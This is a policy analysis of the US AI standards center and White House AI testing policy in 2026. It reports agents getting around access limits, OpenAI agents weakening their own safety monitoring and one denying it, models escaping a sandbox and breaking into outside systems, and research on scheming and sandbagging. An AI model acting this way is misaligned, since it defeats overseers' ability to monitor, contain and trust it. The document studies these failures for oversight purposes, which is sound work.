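The Princeton group addressed the third kind of risk and argued that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even without an adversary. It proposed a way to measure reliability based on engineering for safety-critical systems. Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* drew on real incidents involving agents and on legal and technical ways to maintain "appropriate human control".

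Anthropic (2026) made the most detailed case that NIST's frameworks miss the problem. They deal with outsiders who attack a system and with people who deliberately misuse one, but have no category for an agent that stays within its permissions and does harm anyway. It gave three examples:

- A user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either.
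- An agent without access to email discovers that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent that may not use the personnel system works out people's salaries from budgets, job offers and public information.

The first case is an ordinary misunderstanding. The other two are closer to what worries safety researchers, because the agent gets around a limit that somebody set. Anthropic argues that in all three cases the agent is doing what makes it useful, which is finding ways to reach a goal that the user did not spell out.

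Anthropic then went through NIST's documents one at a time. The guide to attacks on machine learning leaves out failures that have no attacker. A footnote in the draft guide to misuse excludes accidental harm. All seven examples in the guidance on responding to security incidents begin with "an attacker". That guidance also defines an incident partly as something that happens "without lawful authority", but the agent in the calendar example had permission to edit the calendar.

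This is a strong objection to the most common reply, because extending frameworks that all assume a human culprit will not by itself cover cases where the agent is the culprit. It also applies to the center's own request, which defines the third kind of risk by its threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The agent that worked out the salaries arguably threatened none of these, because it had permission to read every document it used.

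Anthropic may overstate the gap in cases that break a clear rule. If company policy forbids sending the price list to outsiders, the agent had no authority to send it, and the existing definition of an incident could apply. Anthropic is also hardly neutral, because it sells agents and benefits if people think of such harm as a failure in which "nothing malfunctioned". But it made a modest request of NIST, for agreed terms that would let people compare and measure these failures.

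Anthropic's reply also discusses NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI. The April 2024 draft listed misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, but NIST removed both before publishing the final version in July 2024. Joe Biden was still president then, and the center was still called the AI Safety Institute. The center's January 2026 request was more explicit about these risks than the final guide.

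The center's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, reported wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that worry about these threats is holding back adoption, and that the principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help people share information and promote standards. The abstract does not distinguish between threats posed by attackers and threats posed by the model itself. Hamin and Edelman, who had seen agents cheat, were two of the five authors.

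### Standards that would help agents spread

While the request was still open, the center started a larger project. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, released on 17 February 2026, sets out three lines of work. The center would help industry write standards for agents and promote American leadership in international standards bodies. It would support open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents communicate with other software. It would also research the security and identity of agents.

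The main risk described in the announcement is that people will not use agents enough. NIST worried about "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if companies could not rely on agents or connect them to their systems. It wanted agents to work securely on behalf of their users. A misaligned agent would not do that, but the announcement did not mention misaligned agents. It did invite people to answer the January request, so the third kind of risk could still enter the work through their responses.

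NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes research on how agents identify themselves to people and to each other, and on security tests that would help consumers compare products. If those tests measured how often an agent breaks its user's rules, as well as how often attackers hijack it, developers would have a commercial reason to fix the problem. The center already has some experience of finding such rule-breaking in logs.

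Identity standards also have some value. With a reliable record of which agent did what and on whose authority, a company could trace an upload to the agent responsible and withdraw its access. This helps keep a small failure from growing, as long as the agent does not bypass the system that identifies it.

### Deception as a monitoring problem

The center's most direct discussion of deceptive AI is in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published on 9 March 2026, the day the request closed. The paper describes the difficulties experts found in monitoring AI systems after release, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops with participants from government, industry and universities.

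They sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring. Security monitoring looks for vulnerabilities to "adversarial attacks and misuse", so by definition the threat is a person. Yet the only difficulty they list specifically under security is detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself. They quote a paper on models that present themselves as cooperative when watched and pursue other goals when detection is unlikely. One workshop participant wanted to know whether a model was trying to subvert its own monitoring, "i.e., scheming".

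An appendix gives typical quotations for each category. One of the two for security is about whether a model has a high propensity for scheming, and the other is about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Neither involves an attacker. The participants evidently thought of a deceptive model as a security problem, and Rao and colleagues kept the quotations even though they did not fit the category's definition. Propensity is also the condition for loss of control that the center's published tests mostly leave out.

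This shows that people at the center could discuss the subject. NIST's public announcement, *New Report*, lists "underexplored methods to detect deceptive behavior" among the highlights. But Rao and colleagues were documenting other people's concerns, and their discussion of deception takes up one paragraph. They ran no experiments on it and offered no guidance on how to detect it.

Much of the material also predated the mandate. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, before Lutnick renamed the institute, and the review of papers stopped in June. Four of the eight authors had left NIST by the time the report came out. The report is stronger evidence that the center was willing to publish an existing concern than that it was doing new work on it.

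Rao and colleagues describe an experiment in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. The companies' accounts of their joint work with the center in 2025 list many kinds of access, but not access to training data. With the access listed, the center could have tested how the companies' models behaved, but it might have struggled to find out what objectives the models had learned.

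Participants also complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and no common way to do so. One participant had tried to find out where to report a model's behaviour, rather than an ordinary security flaw, and found it "unclear still".

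## Testing before release, the June 2026 order and the end of public reports

On 5 May 2026 the center gained early access to models from three more American developers. Within five weeks, administration officials told its staff to stop publishing reports on the models they tested, and President Trump put other agencies in charge of a new, classified testing process.

### More models to test

The center had just changed directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, which Transformer attributed partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, corrected an early version of the story that said Burns would leave the center altogether. Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's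 first term, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

The new agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as covering evaluation before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. The center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably including those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Testing could take place in classified environments, and experts from other agencies could take part.

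Developers often gave the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The purpose was to see the models' "unmitigated capabilities", according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). This makes sense when testing for misuse, because if a model refuses to write an exploit, testers don't learn what a criminal could get from it with a jailbreak.

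Removing safeguards before testing is less clearly right for misalignment. A developer can switch off a filter that sits outside the model without changing the model, and testers may then see behavior the filter would have hidden. But if the developer trains the refusals out, the testers get a model that behaves differently from the one the public will use. To find out whether the price-list agent would upload the confidential file, testers would have to test the version that companies will deploy.

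NIST's announcement refers only to "national security-related capabilities and risks" and names no particular dangers. Since the agreements follow Lutnick's directives, his three examples (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) presumably apply. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* lists cyberattack vulnerabilities, military misuse and national-security flaws, but this list does not appear in NIST's text. Neither the announcement nor the article mentions misalignment.

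The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website later in May. The department gave no reason. The center was still operating, so the deletion did not necessarily mean the testing had stopped.

NIST also disclosed that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The center had published reports on only a handful. Most of what its staff knew about American models was therefore private even before the order to stop publishing, and they may have told a developer about misaligned behaviour without the public learning of it. The published tests are better evidence of what the center was willing to show than of everything it looked for.

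### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI testing on 21 May. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, PBS reported. The version he signed on 2 June gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft.

The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computer systems against hackers. One section deals with testing AI models. In it, Trump put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). He gave them 60 days to set up a process that works roughly like this:

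1. The agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Before deciding, he consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets the definition.
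4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The two sides also choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the planned release to the other trusted partners, so the public might have to wait longer. Press accounts usually describe the 30 days as running up to the public release.

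Developers can decline to take part at any step. The section ends by saying that it must not be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service warned that a major developer might stay out, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that 30 days could be too short to find the risks.

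Companies may not have felt that these reviews were entirely voluntary. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and a company considering refusing a review would have known about that.

### What the order left to the center

The order does not mention the center. The three lead departments have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, when they design the process. But the order does not list Commerce among the officials whom the NSA director consults about the threshold.

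Trump did not cancel any of the duties Lutnick had given the center, and its agreements with developers remained in place, so there were two overlapping programmes. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

It was also uncertain whether the new group could do the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described CISA as "in tatters". The administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

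Loss of control and misalignment do not appear in the order either. The Congressional Research Service saw a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security. Its example of safety is giving models human values, and its example of security is protecting AI from cyberattacks.

The order mentions agents once, in a section on crime. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". That wording describes a person using an agent as a tool for the crime. It fits badly if a company asks an agent to compare prices and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to get them, because nobody employed the agent to do that.

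The order still leaves some room for work on misalignment. The classified benchmarks determine which models are covered, but Trump did not specify what the government should do with a covered model during the 30 days. Testers could spend some of that time checking whether the model breaks rules that get in its way. The center's staff would be an obvious choice to do this testing because they had found agents breaking rules this way in their own logs, but the order does not guarantee them access.

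Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI in national security. The Congressional Research Service quotes it as stating that the AI systems the military and intelligence agencies adopt should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A model that pursued its own aims would fail that standard, so the agencies might have to test for misalignment before buying a system. But this protects the government only as a customer, because a company could go on using a model that the Pentagon had rejected.

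### The halt in publishing

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 9 June, in an article by Amrith Ramkumar headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". According to Gizmodo's account of the article, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had directed the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the June order. The center would still test models internally and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

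The directive came as officials worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. That worry is a reason to be careful with reports on dangerous capabilities, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help someone decide how to misuse it, but it is a poor reason to withhold findings about misalignment. A company about to give a model access to its files would very much want to know that the model sometimes switches off its monitor, and a criminal would gain little from the same information.

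Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to reconsider in a letter dated 26 June, which his office published as *CAISI Letter* (2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but wanted the center to keep working alongside the agency and to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before the halt.

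The center published again in July, on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It is unclear whether Budd's letter had anything to do with this. The Kimi K3 report was entirely about hacking, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model. If that report was safe to publish, the danger of helping hackers can't be the whole reason for withholding reports on American models, whose developers can still restrict access to them. A wish to spare American companies embarrassment or protect their trade secrets would better explain the difference, though there is no direct evidence of either.

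Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months as director. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and Quartz (2026) reported that the department planned to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST in June, took over as acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

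### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to publish it.

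Officials said publicly that the framework was for testing cybersecurity capabilities and risks, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. Most of the other details come from people who were briefed on the meetings and spoke to the press. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is a closed one, meaning that its weights are not public, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two terms.
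- The framework excludes open-weight models, and it adds that nothing in it should restrict them after release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment. Only some employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to hand over models that are nearly ready for release, instead of early versions.

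The term "national security risks" is broader than the cyber capabilities in the June order. It could include loss of control, and Paul Scharre interpreted evasion of human control as a national security risk in 2023. Without a definition, it could also mean only hacking. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has published an assessment that the leaked parts do not seem to address many core concerns about AI safety.

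Testing a nearly finished model gives testers a better idea of how the public version will act, because training can change a model's behaviour until shortly before release. But a review just before release would come too late for any loss of control that began while the company was using the model internally.

The exemption for open-weight models matters because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. In a later *SCOOP*, Mitchell (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering including such models. Until then, tests of closed models give the government perhaps half a year's notice of what open models will be able to do, since GLM-5.2 was about that far behind American models in the center's tests. They give much less notice of what open models will tend to do, because that depends on how each developer trains its own model.

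### What a hacking test can show

Suppose the NSA finds that a new model can break into a simulated company network when told to. The testers now want to know whether it would break into a real network without being told to.

It helps to divide the chance of such an attack, on any one task, into three factors:

P(unprompted break-in) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given the opportunity) × P(success, given the attempt)

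These factors correspond to Bengio and colleagues' conditions of opportunity, propensity and capability. A hacking benchmark estimates the capability factor. Since no factor can be greater than one, the product of all three cannot be greater than that estimate. If a model succeeds in only one attempt in a thousand, it will break in on at most one task in a thousand, even if it tries on every task.

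A hacking test is therefore useful for ruling out weak models, but it becomes much less informative as models improve. Two models that each succeed in 70% of their attempts get the same score, even if one attempts an unprompted break-in on one in a hundred tasks where it would help and the other on one in a million. Given the same opportunities, the first would successfully break in 10,000 times as often.

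Even the ceiling depends on an assumption about propensity, namely that the model performed as well as it could during the test. A model that deliberately underperformed would look safer than it is. Removing safeguards helps with open refusals but does not necessarily reveal deliberate underperformance.

A hacking score measures capability but isn't a reliable guide to propensity, because the evidence on whether the two rise together is mixed. More capable models generally cheated more on the impossible tasks from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, but not in UK AISI's hacking tests.

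Testers can learn more from the logs of a hacking test than from its score, as when a model tried to get into UK AISI's own evaluation systems. If the NSA's testers list the machines a model may attack and then search the logs for attacks on any others, their benchmark will also give some evidence of propensity.

That evidence would be hard to interpret, though, because a model told to hack one machine may treat hacking a second one as part of the job. A cleaner test would start from a harmless task, such as the price comparison. The testers could put one supplier's prices behind a login page with a known security flaw, forbid the agent to bypass any login, and count how often it does so anyway.

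Testers would need many runs, because a rare failure can still matter. If an agent behaves well in all of 300 independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. (The rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the number of runs.) At a rate of 1%, a model placed in the same situation a million times would attempt about 10,000 break-ins. Testers could do thousands of automated runs in 30 days, so the length of the review is probably not the main obstacle, but they would have to decide that this behavior was worth testing for.

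A threshold based on hacking skill is therefore a reasonable way to choose some of the models that need a closer look. But it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking and good at, say, quietly sabotaging safety research. And once a model is over the threshold, its score is almost no help in predicting how often it would attack without instructions.

### The argument about secrecy

The order classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, which the administration still decided not to publish. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

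There are better arguments for keeping at least some of it secret. Developers can train a model towards a public test, as may have happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A developer that knew the threshold could also aim just below it. And knowing which models the NSA considers the most dangerous would help a foreign intelligence service decide which ones to steal.

Companies also have to trust the government with their most valuable property. The Next Web reported that several federal officials had publicly questioned whether the government should have early access at all, because hostile states might target it. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about collecting so much sensitive data in federal systems. The framework's strict rules on storing and accessing models look like a response to these concerns, but such rules don't have to be secret.

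Secrecy would even help a programme testing for misalignment. Published test scenarios could end up in the training data of the next generation of models, which would then be more likely to recognise the tests and behave well in them.

All of this supports keeping test questions and some results private, at least until the developer has fixed the problems testers found. It does little to justify hiding which kinds of risk the government tests for, how long a review can last or who gets early access.

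The critics came from groups that rarely agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, told Fortune (2026) and others in a public post that this was "the rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public" and could not work if only the companies had read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, feared something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. He considered it a de facto licensing regime, which the June order had ruled out.

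The Next Web similarly argued that a company can't challenge a finding that its model is covered if it can't see the benchmark or the threshold, and that a voluntary review then starts to work as a condition of release. Semafor also reported fears in the industry that firms outside the August briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

Tech Policy Press used the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to argue that nobody had defined when the 30-day time limit begins, what would justify an extension or what happens when it expires. It wanted release to be the default at that point, unless the government cited a specific legal power and gave its reasons. This would protect companies from an endless review. If officials ever held back a model because of how it behaved, they would also have to say so openly and find legal authority for it, which the June order does not provide.

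The most serious problem for the study of loss of control is that nobody outside can check the work. The center's best findings on agents were persuasive because its staff described the tasks, counted the failures and admitted where their own instructions had been poor. Other researchers could repeat the tests or object to them. Classified findings that a model is safe or dangerous have to be taken on trust.

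The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, listed much of what the public would not be told, including the companies and criteria involved, the trusted partners and the reasoning behind each outcome. With the center's reports on American models also on hold, outsiders can no longer expect to learn from the government:

- whether a particular American model has been through a review, and which agency tested it
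- whether the testers looked for anything besides hacking skill
- whether a model broke its instructions during the tests, and how often
- whether the developer changed the model as a result
- whether a delayed release was due to a dangerous skill, misaligned behaviour or a slow office

Developers can still publish their own accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after their work with the center in 2025. But they choose what to include, and the June order allows nondisclosure requirements when the government gets access to a model. It is unclear whether these requirements would also stop a company from describing what the government found.

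Semafor reported that officials had told companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

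## The agent incidents of 2026 and Washington's response

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The White House kept its August testing framework private, and its main public response was a voluntary accord on 29 September, in which six companies promised to police themselves.

### What the agents did

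OpenAI had the most incidents. One of its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model had got past an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

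Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Four days later OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" persistence taken too far, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

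Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between 30 July and 9 September, all during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic attributed the break-ins only partly to this mistake. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

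In October Anthropic added that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report this.

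Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Google's models entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express.

These accounts describe at least two kinds of failure. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, people had accidentally removed the barrier and misinformed the model about its environment. At OpenAI, the barrier was in place and the model got past it. Both would look like an intrusion to the victim, but more careful configuration would have prevented only the first.

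The press accounts do not describe the center detecting or investigating any of these incidents. It may have helped in private, since it had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and had stopped reporting on American models. It had announced no agreement with Meta. The British institute, by contrast, had found and publicly reported an incident from its own tests that July.

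### A demonstrable risk, short of loss of control

After the summer of 2026, no one could plausibly call an agent attacking outside systems on its own initiative a hypothetical danger, as they still could in June 2025. Lutnick had told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", and the incidents qualify even if the phrase covers only harm that has already happened, because an unauthorised entry into a health insurance portal is a harm, although a small one here. Cybersecurity was also the first of Lutnick's three examples, so the center would hardly have needed to stretch its mandate to study the cases.

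If "demonstrable" means that an evaluator can show the risk to someone else, the incidents qualify with a reservation, because the companies hold the logs and the center cannot compel them to share. If a company cooperated, the center's staff could repeat the original task in a sealed environment and measure how often the model went beyond its limits.

It is less certain what the incidents demonstrate. A sceptic could say that the models in Anthropic's four cases were doing the hacking task the testers had given them, that they believed the targets were simulated, and that a person had made the mistake. The best reply is Anthropic's own finding that the models carried on despite strong evidence that the targets were real. They should have stopped when they saw that evidence, even though they had believed the targets were simulated.

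This is evidence of recklessness, which is one form of misalignment, but weak evidence that a model would attack anyone while doing ordinary office work. The two cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring are more relevant to loss of control, because people need monitoring to notice a problem and stop it. Laboratory experiments had already produced such behaviour, but often under instructions to succeed "at all costs". OpenAI's agents did it after routine instructions, and one gave a false account afterwards.

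All three of Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control were therefore present to some degree. The models had the skill to enter real systems, some tendency to use it when they should not have, and the opportunity to do so, which arose by accident or because they got past a barrier.

The incidents still fall well short of the full definition, which requires having no clear way to regain control. None of these accounts describes a company that tried to stop a model and failed, or a model that copied itself somewhere its developer could not reach. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incidents would count as "deviation", the mildest degree, because the harm was fairly easy to contain.

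Delays in detection complicate this a little. The company in the price-list example can cut off its agent in the morning only if somebody notices the upload. When a company takes weeks to discover what its model did, nobody really controlled the model while it acted, even though the company could have stopped it at any time. In Philadelphia the result was one false tip. A more capable system with wider access could do much more in two months, and might make itself harder to stop.

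Most of these incidents also happened during tests or internal use, too early for the August framework's review of nearly finished models to have prevented them.

### Four layers of self-policing

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a White House lunch on 29 September. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the center test its models, did not sign.

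The text takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
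2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company deals with the problems.

The first layer goes further than anything Lutnick wrote for the center. It covers the same three dangers as his statement but adds alignment, which it treats as equal to capabilities. Deutscher's summary of the hacking commitment, that companies should block their models from launching cyberattacks, could describe a defence against criminals. Mascellino's fuller version, which includes the phrase about unintended ways, also covers a model that attacks without being told to, and he links it to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and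 OpenAI.

Covering training as well as deployment also goes further than the June order, which dealt with access to a model before its release.

The four layers address containment only indirectly. A company that wants to keep its models out of other people's systems will need sandboxes or similar controls, but the layers set no standard for their strength. They also contain no commitment on shutdown. The signatories did not promise to be able to stop a model within a certain time, to test whether it accepts being stopped, or to pause training after a serious incident. They promised to remedy problems, and each company decides whether that means switching something off.

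Suppose that, under this arrangement, a monitor records that the price-list agent has uploaded the confidential file. The internal team has already staged such an upload to check that the monitor catches it, and the outside auditor has repeated the test. The directors read about the real upload and tell management to fix the agent. This would be a good outcome, and better than many companies could manage today. But the reports go to the board, so neither the center nor the agent's other customers would necessarily learn about the upload.

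The companies already had several of the practices in place when they signed, as Deutscher points out, and the safeguards had not always worked. The outside audit and the board committee probably matter most, because they bring in people who do not have to ship the next model. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, another internal team might have had no more success than the people who gave those warnings, but a board committee that received the warnings directly might have had more.

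Critics focused on who sets the terms of oversight. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). A company could, for example, hire an auditor to check only its defences against hacking and pass, even if no one had examined how its agents behave in ordinary work. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked who audits the auditors, and saw a "giant loophole" (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from a rule that auditors need accreditation, but her question is fair because an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

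The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". It may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, according to the text, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises, ABC News reported.

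### The Super Intelligence Force and the advisers' report

At the signing, Trump also told reporters that the White House was considering a 10-person AI safety committee and that he would name an "AI czar" by the end of the week, Deutscher reported. In early November the White House said in a statement to the Associated Press that he had formally established a Super Intelligence Force. It is unclear whether this is the committee he had in mind, and the statement included no specific duty for it to test models or investigate incidents.

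According to the same statement, Trump had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to write a report on risks. The report could be the first time the White House addresses loss of control by name since Biden's order, but the statement did not specify which risks the advisers would examine. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

The report's content will depend heavily on who writes it. When Trump re-established the council in January 2025, he made his science adviser and his special adviser for AI its co-chairs, and those posts went to Michael Kratsios and Sacks. Kratsios complained in July 2025 that NIST had lost its way with "x-risk evals". He might have changed his mind after a year of incidents, or the report might deal mainly with jobs, hacking and China. The council can only advise, so if it recommended tests for misalignment,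 some agency would still have to run them.

### A new name for the center

On the day of the accord, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super intelligence", or SI, in government use, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably follows from that order.

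Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI of every kind, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. His stated objection to the old term was that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. AI safety researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything, and many of the worst scenarios for loss of control involve such a system. Because Trump's usage is broader, the office's name does not by itself show that it has taken on loss of control.

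*Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the change as part of an effort by politicians and executives to counter the public backlash against AI and data centres. But in a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents preferred the term "artificial intelligence" and only 9% preferred "super intelligence".

### Closer to the White House

The change in whom the center reports to may matter more than the name. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim rests on their word. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

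Critics fear that the White House could politicise the center's decisions, and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy on such powerful technology. The center's study of cheating named only American models as having cheated successfully. The White House has little reason to want more findings like that, because it treats American dominance in AI as part of the president's legacy.

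Others think the move could help. An office close to the president may get more attention and money, and the center had been short of both. Trump had left the center out of the June order on testing. With an informal line to the White House, its staff might at least join the discussions where officials decide who tests what.

The center already had little of the independence that the critics want to protect. Being inside the Commerce Department did not stop Lutnick from rewriting the center's purpose in a press statement, or officials outside the department from telling it in June to pause its public reports, well before anyone described the new arrangement. The White House answered questions about the center by talking about the Super Intelligence Force, which is not a good sign for the center's prominence. Under an informal arrangement, nobody outside can tell whether a finding disappeared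 for a scientific reason or a political one. If the center published its test results on a fixed schedule, it would matter much less who its staff reported to.

Leadership is part of the same problem, because an acting director who also runs all of NIST has less time to argue for an unpopular line of research.

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. That implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. The House Science Committee's draft bill of June would authorise $20 million for the center, about a quarter of the British figure. The center's current annual budget would cover six projects at the $1.5 million limit per project in AI Forge's first cycle.

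The center can do useful work on misalignment with a small budget. It found cheating agents by searching logs it already had, and a test in which an agent has to choose between a rule and a shortcut needs no laboratory or dangerous materials. But investigating a break-in takes experienced people weeks, and the same people would also have to keep up with new models from several American and Chinese companies.

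The Associated Press compared the center's work with that of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. The center was doing only the testing.

### What Congress could require

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a much stronger system a year before the accord. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy instead of at the center. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before releasing a model or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would collect evidence on loss of control and other dangers, then propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

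The bill's definition of loss of control includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so it would cover most of the incidents of 2026. The definition is a poor one for deciding when there is an emergency, but it is less of a problem in a bill about testing, because testers need to record small failures to estimate the chance of large ones. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and in autumn 2026 the federal government was still relying on voluntary commitments.

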